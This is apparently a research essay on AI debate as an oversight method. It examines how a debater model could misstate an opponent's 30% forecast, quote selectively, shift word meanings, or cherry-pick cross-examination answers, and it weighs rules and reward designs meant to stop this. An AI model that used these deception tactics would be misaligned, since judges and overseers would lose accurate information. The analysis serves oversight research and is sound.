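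One convention that competitive debating teaches its judges could protect B's misstatement. The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC) tell judges to consider only what speakers said, and not to fill in gaps in a team's rebuttal. This is fair in a contest between students, who should win through their own arguments. In AI debate, a judge who follows it too strictly might accept B's version of the forecast because A ran out of words. A reasonable compromise is to let the judge look up A's forecast but not invent arguments for A. The WSDC's advice to take good notes is more directly useful, provided the notes include the "30%".

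### Several judges

A panel of judges may do better or worse than one judge, depending on whether its members talk to each other. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points to Condorcet's jury theorem, under which majority voting makes fairly good judges better as a group and fairly bad judges worse. If five independent judges each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time, but this falls to 32% if each has a 40% chance.

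Few judges may notice a misstatement, and if the judges vote without conferring, the others could outvote them. In the detective debates, 30% of judges named the manipulated side. If each of five independent judges had that chance of noticing B's misstatement, a majority would notice it only 16% of the time, but at least one would notice it 83% of the time. A judge who noticed could show the others A's original sentence. Mellers and colleagues found that working in teams improved forecasts, which gives some support to letting judges confer. Conferring would help less with five copies of one AI model, since they would tend to miss the same things.

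Guthrie and colleagues suggest a different way to use two judges, in which one handles material that might mislead and the other decides the case without seeing it. In a debate, the first judge could compare B's report with the March analysis and replace the report with A's own words before passing the transcript on. The second judge would never read that A "predicted" an opening. Guthrie and colleagues warn that using two judges can be expensive. In this arrangement, the second judge also couldn't see any mistake the first judge made.

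### Too much suspicion

A judge who expects misstatements may start rejecting fair criticism, much as *puisque* seemed to make French readers warier of accurate reports as well as distorted ones. Debater A could then escape blame for a bad forecast by accusing B of attacking a straw man.

To detect this, experimenters need debates in which the accusation is fair as well as debates in which it isn't. For a plant that stayed shut, they could include these cases:

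| What A wrote | What B tells the judge | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| "30%" | A predicted an opening | Reject the accusation |
| "will open" | A predicted an opening | Accept the accusation |
| "80%" | A gave an opening an 80% chance | Trust A somewhat less |
| "could open" | A gave no odds | Accept that the forecast was vague |

They should then report how often judges miss a misstatement separately from how often judges reject a fair criticism. Elasky and colleagues separated wrong approvals from wrong rejections in a similar way. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of all verdicts that wrongly approved a solution was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than in consultancy, while the share that wrongly rejected one differed by less than 3 points. The critics had therefore not just made those judges more negative.

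Which error matters more depends partly on how common misstatements are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unprepared judge catches 30% of misstatements and rejects 5% of fair criticisms, while a warned judge catches 80% and rejects 25%. If 60 of 100 criticisms are misstatements, the warning reduces the number of errors from 44 to 22. If only 20 are, it increases them from 18 to 24. A warning that works may therefore become harmful, because debaters will misstate forecasts less often while judges remain just as suspicious. Judges can avoid most of this problem by looking up the original words, which gives them a reason to reject only the criticisms that don't match.

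Prepared judges might also reward needless hedging. Suppose the evidence supports a 95% chance of some event, and A says 60% to be safe. A's expected Brier score is 0.17, much worse than the roughly 0.05 it would expect from saying 95%. Experimenters could show judges the same case with "95%", "60%" and "could", and see which version the judges trust most. If preparation shifts their trust towards "60%" or "could", a debater trained with these judges would learn to understate what the evidence supports.

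## Protocol rules that preserve what was claimed

Even a well-prepared judge will miss some misstatements and reject some fair criticism. Debate rules can help the judge by making B's misstatement harder to write or by automatically showing A's "30%" next to it.

### Checking quotations

In Khan and colleagues' system, software marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the story exactly, and the judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations. To protect A, developers could also store the debaters' speeches and any documents they cite, and run the same check whenever one debater quotes the other. They would have to require a quotation for every claim that a debater attributes to someone. Otherwise B could still write that A predicted a June opening, with no quotation for the software to check.

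This rule would catch invented quotations, but it can miss quotations that leave out a probability. Suppose A wrote in March, "There is a 30% chance that the plant will open by June." B can tell the judge that A wrote "the plant will open by June". The software would verify this quotation because A wrote those words in that order. The check would then help B, because the judge is instructed to trust verified quotations.

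Requiring debaters to quote whole sentences would fix this example, but A might have put the number or a condition in the previous sentence. Software could instead show the judge the paragraph around each quotation. The judge would have more to read, but the added text need not count toward the debaters' word limit.

Khan and colleagues tested how much quotations help by having GPT-4-Turbo judge debates with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. Accuracy was highest with quotations only and lowest with arguments only, where debaters defending wrong answers found it easier to lie. Consultancy showed the same pattern. However, the quotations all came from a story rather than from an opponent.

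The researchers also found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions. Having the software reject a speech with an unverified quotation would be safer than labeling the quotation and relying on the judge. Debaters also need to choose the right quotations. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly.

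### Rules from the courtroom

In American trials, a lawyer can object that an opponent's question misstates a witness's testimony. If the trial judge agrees, the opponent has to rephrase the question before the witness answers, and a court reporter can read the testimony back. A similar rule in debate would let A object to the word "predicted" before B builds an argument on it.

The rule of completeness deals with selective quotation. Under Rule 106 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, when one party introduces part of a statement, the other may require that any other part "that in fairness ought to be considered at the same time" be introduced too, without waiting for its own turn. The jury then doesn't have to hear the fragment alone. In the plant debate, A could use this rule to restore "There is a 30% chance that" to B's quotation.

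Both rules rely on a neutral trial judge who can consult the record. A debate judge who would miss a misstatement might also rule badly on an objection to it, so developers would probably need a separate model with access to all the documents. Debaters could abuse the rules by objecting constantly, or by demanding so much context that the judge overlooks a damaging quotation. Limits on failed objections and on the length of added text would help.

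Michael and colleagues compare AI debate with adversarial litigation, whose critics complain that lawyers distort facts and ambush opponents with undisclosed evidence. AI debate can avoid differences in skill by using the same model on both sides, but Michael and colleagues consider it an open question whether weighing two hostile versions of the facts leads to the truth. They did not test courtroom rules, and nobody else seems to have tested them in AI debate.

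### A register of claims

Another way to protect a forecast is to write it down in a form that leaves little to interpret. The register described here is a proposal, not a feature of existing debate systems, although forecasting tournaments keep similar records. Each entry states a proposition, a probability and a deadline, and software scores it with the Brier score once the outcome is known. For the plant debate in July, the register might contain these entries:

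| Proposition | Debater | Probability | Deadline | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The battery plant ships its first cells | A | 30% | 30 June | No | 0.09 |
| The carmaker meets its sales target | A | 20% | 31 December | Not yet known | |
| The carmaker meets its sales target | B | 65% | 31 December | Not yet known | |

If B says that A predicted a June opening, the software can display the first entry beside the accusation. B must also commit to a number in the register. If the carmaker misses its target, A will score 0.04 and B 0.42. If it meets the target, A will score 0.64 and B 0.12.

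The main drawback is the effort of writing precise propositions. "Opens" could mean a ceremony or a first shipment, so the debaters must agree on a definition beforehand. Scores can also arrive too late to be useful. A developer who trains debaters in July can't wait until December for the reward, and would have to use questions with short deadlines or past events that the models don't know about.

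A proper scoring rule also stops guaranteeing honesty if the debater has something else to gain from the number. A wants the judge to think the plant is unlikely to open. Suppose that lowering the stated probability from 100% to 0% would add 0.2 to A's reward through persuasion, in proportion to the change, and that the developer subtracts the Brier score multiplied by a weight *w*. If A's true estimate is *p*, A does best by stating

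*p* − 0.2/(2*w*).

With a weight of 1 on accuracy, A will say 20% when it believes 30%. With a weight of 4, it will say 27.5%, so a heavier weight reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

The developer also shouldn't simply reward whichever debater has the better score. Suppose A believes that the plant has a 30% chance of opening and B has registered 20%. If A honestly says 30%, it will beat B only if the plant opens. If A says 10%, it will beat B if the plant stays shut, which A thinks is 70% likely. Rewarding A by the size of the difference between the two scores removes this incentive to misreport, because A can't change B's score.

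Debaters could also fill the register with easy forecasts. A debater who gave 95% to an event that didn't happen scores 0.90 on it. Adding nineteen 99% forecasts that all come true improves their average to about 0.05. Scoring both debaters on the same propositions would prevent this, particularly if neither debater chooses all of them.

### Corrections and penalties

A right of correction would let A answer B's accusation without using up A's word limit, even after the final speeches. To keep A from adding arguments, the rule could limit corrections to A's original words and their location, which software would insert directly below B's claim. Because corrections would contain only existing text, they shouldn't restart the competition over length that researchers have seen in debate training.

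A could still interrupt B's case with quotations that correct nothing. A small deduction for each unnecessary correction would discourage this, though someone would have to decide which corrections were unnecessary. Correction by quotation appears to be untested, since the experiments that removed rebuttals used judges who could already see the material.

A related rule, suggested by Michael and colleagues, would require at least one more round after the judge changes sides. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong in their experiment, the judge changed sides and ended the debate at once, so nobody could answer the judge's new reasoning. Under this rule, if B's accusation changed the judge's mind, A would have a chance to quote the March forecast.

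Correcting B's misstatement doesn't penalize B. The strictest penalty is to make B lose the debate. In *Writeup*, a report on OpenAI's debate research in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. Any debater the judge caught lying or misleading should therefore lose. The researchers worried that, under this rule, training might reward a debater too little for becoming somewhat less dishonest.

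An automatic loss can also produce the wrong verdict. Michael and colleagues report at least one case in which the debater defending the right answer lied because it seemed the best strategy. A better rule might reduce the debater's training reward and let the judge choose the answer as usual.

The size of the penalty matters. Suppose that a misstatement raises B's chance of winning by 10 percentage points if it passes and lowers it by only 2 points if A exposes it, which happens 30% of the time. Before any penalty, B gains

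0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4 points

on average. To make the misstatement unprofitable, the penalty must exceed 6.4/0.3, or about 21 points. If the rule also wrongly punishes 5% of accurate reports, each accurate report costs B about one point on average. B would then stop making fair criticisms that gain it less than a point.

If A received the points that B lost, A could gain by provoking mistakes, for instance by putting the 30% in a footnote. The points B loses should therefore go to no one. But then the two debaters' rewards would no longer add up to a fixed total, and many debate designs and mathematical proofs assume that they do.

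### Restating a view to its holder's satisfaction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised a stricter practice, which he credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Before criticising a view, you restate it so clearly and fairly that the person who holds it would thank you, then mention what you agree with and what you have learned from it.

As a debate rule, this would require B to get A's approval for B's description of the March forecast before attacking the forecast. A would reject "A predicted a June opening" and accept "A gave a June opening a 30% chance". The rule also works for claims without numbers, where software can't easily tell whether a paraphrase is fair.

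The rule adds an exchange for each claim that B wants to criticise. A could also block criticism by rejecting every description. To prevent this, the rule could let A refuse only once. A would then have to write its own description in 25 words or fewer, and B could criticise that. A might soften a "will" into a "probably" in this description, so software would have to show A's original sentence as well.

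Debaters probably wouldn't adopt this practice unless the rules required it. Accurate restatement brought speakers no significant benefit in Younis's experiments, although readers didn't know whether the opponent had approved it. It might have more effect if readers could see the approval.

### Ambiguous words and cross-examination

All these rules work less well when the original claim is ambiguous. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in debates between people on difficult physics questions. In the early debates, which had few rules, dishonest debaters avoided questions and kept changing the subject. When the researchers made debaters pick one claim at a time and argue about its parts, in statements of at most 250 characters, dishonest debaters responded by changing what their words meant.

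In one example, a dishonest debater said that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's "displacement" increases and the water spills over. The word could mean the water displaced by the ice alone, which does increase, but needn't make the water spill over. It could also include the water displaced by the trapped air, and an increase in that total would cause a spill, but the total doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack. An honest opponent could explain the trick, but not reliably within the space allowed. Judges couldn't simply penalise ambiguity either, because honest debaters also wrote ambiguous sentences.

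The proposed solution is cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent taken just after it wrote the disputed words. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it can't adapt its answer to the latest attack. The debater can then show the exchange to the judge.

A simpler example concerns prime numbers. The four primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. A dishonest debater says there are five, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", and so counts 5 twice. The honest debater asks a copy what "between" means. If the copy says it excludes 5, only 7 is left and the second count is wrong. If the copy says it includes 5, the two counts overlap and can't simply be added. The copy has to choose a meaning before it knows which part the honest debater will attack.

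Cross-examination could settle what a forecast meant in the same way. Suppose A wrote in March that the plant "could" open by June. B could ask a copy of A from March what probability it had in mind. If the copy says 30%, B can't fairly say that A predicted an opening, and A can't later claim to have meant 5%. This requires the developer to have saved A's model and everything it had read at the time. It wouldn't work for a human analyst's forecast, because there would be no copy of the analyst to question.

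Debaters can exploit this rule by choosing among repeated answers, particularly when the forecast is vague. Barnes and colleagues let debaters ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. Suppose the copy usually answers that "could" meant 30% but answers "more likely than not" one time in ten. B then has a 65% chance of getting that second answer at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Showing the judge all ten answers would prevent this, but the judge would have more to read.

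Barnes and colleagues say cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they don't report how much it improved verdicts. They also suspect that the game has no stable best strategy, because a debater must be consistent with its own copies but also unpredictable to an opponent that is itself a copy.

One proposed version for human debaters uses teams of two. One member leaves the room and later answers the question, having seen only the earlier part of the debate. The opposing team must then guess which of two answers came from the absent member, and wins the debate if it guesses correctly. This version was untested when it was proposed. A reader pointed out that a team expecting to lose would always want to issue this challenge, because a random guess wins half the time.

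### Making probabilities part of the game

Cross-examination doesn't help if neither debater knows where an argument goes wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick test can show both debaters that the number isn't prime, yet neither may be able to find a factor. Her opponent, Bob, then knows that at least one of the ten claims is false but can't say which.

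Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Bob express this uncertainty. He could give each of the ten claims a 10% chance of being false, and Alice would then have to show that one of his probabilities was wrong. In the July 2026 version of the paper, the protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Software draws a yes or no at random with that probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
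2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together would settle it. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of answers to them.
4. Software draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the claim. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.
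5. Alice chooses one subclaim to examine. Bob's probability for it carries over, and the process repeats from step 2 with larger rewards.
6. When the claim is small enough, the judge decides whether it is true, and the software compares the verdict with Bob's last probability.

Suppose Bob says there is a 50% chance that the carmaker will miss its sales target, and Alice says this is too low. She breaks the claim into subclaims about the plant, demand and a rival's prices. If Bob's probabilities for the subclaims imply an 80% chance of missing the target, Alice gains 0.30 on average, before the software scales the reward for that round.

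The software uses Bob's 30% directly, so nobody can win by describing it as "will". Bob writes only numbers in the formal protocol, so he couldn't misreport someone else's forecast unless developers also let him argue in prose. Alice could still submit "the March analysis predicted a June opening" as a subclaim. Bob could give it a low probability, and if Alice chose to examine it, the judge would eventually have to compare the subclaim with the analysis.

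Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Alice does best by answering almost all questions correctly. Three of the paper's later authors found and corrected an error in the original proof's definition of a stable argument. The corrected result still concerns average rewards over many questions, so it doesn't ensure that the judge will be right in any particular debate.

One condition is that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in an honest argument. Another is that small errors in the subclaims don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. If a conclusion depends on ten steps that must all be right, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have up to a 10% chance of being wrong. But if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is only that most of the studies find this, a 1% chance of error in each study gives at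 most a 4% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

This difference grows with each level of subclaims. With three levels, developers would need on the order of 64 (4³) debates to get a useful training signal from the drug argument, but 1,000 (10³) from the ten-step argument. The protocol therefore suits forecasts that rest on several independent kinds of evidence better than those that rest on a long chain of conditions. If Alice's only correct argument is too fragile, she may lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because Bob can still defeat false arguments, whether or not they are fragile.

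Bob may need a lot of computing power to do so. The proof's limit on his computation includes a factor that rises from 64 with two subclaims per round to about a billion with ten. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives a less technical account of the original version. In the discussion below it, Irving adds that Bob must have access to whatever Alice knows, or she could hide a flaw from him. Barnes argues there that the protocol doesn't resolve her original examples of obfuscated arguments, because it rejects some honest arguments in order to block misleading ones.

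The proof also relies on the judge's final decisions being correct. A reader asked what would happen if people always found negative-sounding claims improbable, and Irving agreed that systematic bias can break the protocol. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists protection against such bias as an open research problem. Systematic bias is especially relevant to forecasts. If a judge treats any forecast as wrong when the less likely outcome happens, Alice can steer the debate to a subclaim about whether some forecaster was "right" and win there.

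Finally, training has to find the strategies that the proof describes. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety argument based on debate also needs evidence that the model isn't missing much larger rewards because it never tried the right behaviour.

Guan and Hou trained small Llama models on the protocol, using questions about long stories. They trained Bob to improve his Brier score, while a stronger model stood in for the final judge. Bob's scores fluctuated without steadily improving, and his accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate, all his probabilities were close to 50%, even though he had the story. Alice often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim, and her average reward stayed near or below zero.

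Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and argue that the small size of the models isn't the only cause. Their evidence for this is limited, because the largest model had only 8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and Alice's behaviour barely changed in the runs with the smallest model. The experiment shows that these models failed to learn the game, but we can't infer from it how well capable players would do.

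### Letting the speakers agree

A more radical change is to stop rewarding speakers for defeating each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two AI consultants start with different answers, look for the point on which their disagreement depends, and then each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then reads it and chooses an answer.

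In the plant example, both speakers would try to find out what the March analysis said, and neither would gain from misquoting it. But they might still forget the 30% and agree that the forecast failed, so the judge would see no dispute to investigate.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in science, where exactly one of the two consultants started with the right answer. The table shows average accuracy for two pairs of consultants.

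| Consultants | Better consultant alone | Judge reads two separate consultants | Judge reads a debate | Judge reads a collaborative discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |

Across both pairs, judges were right 62.1% of the time after collaboration and 49.2% after debate. But the better consultant in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, so a judge who knew which model was better could have done slightly better by following it.

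The benefit also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, the researchers ranked three judges by how well they answered the questions without help. Collaboration beat debate by 6.3 percentage points on average with the weakest judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. The researchers suggest that a stronger judge can learn from the conflict in a debate.

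In the collaborative discussions, the consultants reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in all but two of 607 cases. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, about four in ten discussions ended with both consultants accepting the wrong answer. Their stated confidence was little help in spotting these errors. When consultants kept or adopted a wrong answer, their average Brier scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.55, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always stating 50% confidence.

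Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they did not use the method in training. If developers rewarded consultants for reaching an agreement that the judge accepts, two copies of a model could learn to agree on whatever sounds most plausible. Consultants who collaborate have no motive to misquote each other, but they also lose the motive to expose each other's errors.

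### Rules for a lone consultant

Several of these rules can't work in ordinary consultancy because nobody is there to correct the consultant, object to a partial quotation or approve a description. Prover-estimator debate and collaborative disagreement resolution need a second AI system by definition.

Verified quotation can still work in consultancies, and both Khan and colleagues and Michael and colleagues used it there, but it doesn't supply evidence that the consultant leaves out. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer in 74% of the consultancies they got wrong. These consultants often quoted accurately but left out the passages that would have proved them wrong. When no contrary evidence appeared, the judge couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or it didn't exist.

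Software could apply a version of the completeness rule without waiting for an objection. If a consultant mentions the engineers' forecast, the software could show the judge every sentence in the report that mentions both the plant and a date. A register would also work, as long as someone other than the consultant wrote the entries and the judge could search them directly. Neither would help if the original forecast was missing from the files.

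The judge could also cross-examine a copy of the consultant, but a copy that already knew which answer to defend might repeat the same misstatement. The judge would do better to give the report to a fresh copy with no side to defend and ask it what probability the engineers gave. This adds a second source of information, so the procedure is no longer strictly consultancy, but it takes much less work than a full debate.

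Auditors could check consultancies afterwards and penalize misstatements. Suppose that misreporting a forecast raises a consultant's chance of convincing the judge by 10 percentage points, and that auditors check one consultancy in ten and catch every misstatement in it. If convincing the judge earns a reward of 1, the misstatement adds 0.1 to the consultant's average reward. The penalty would have to exceed 1, the whole reward for winning, to make the misstatement unprofitable. Automatic checks on every consultancy could use a much smaller penalty but would need access to the original forecast.
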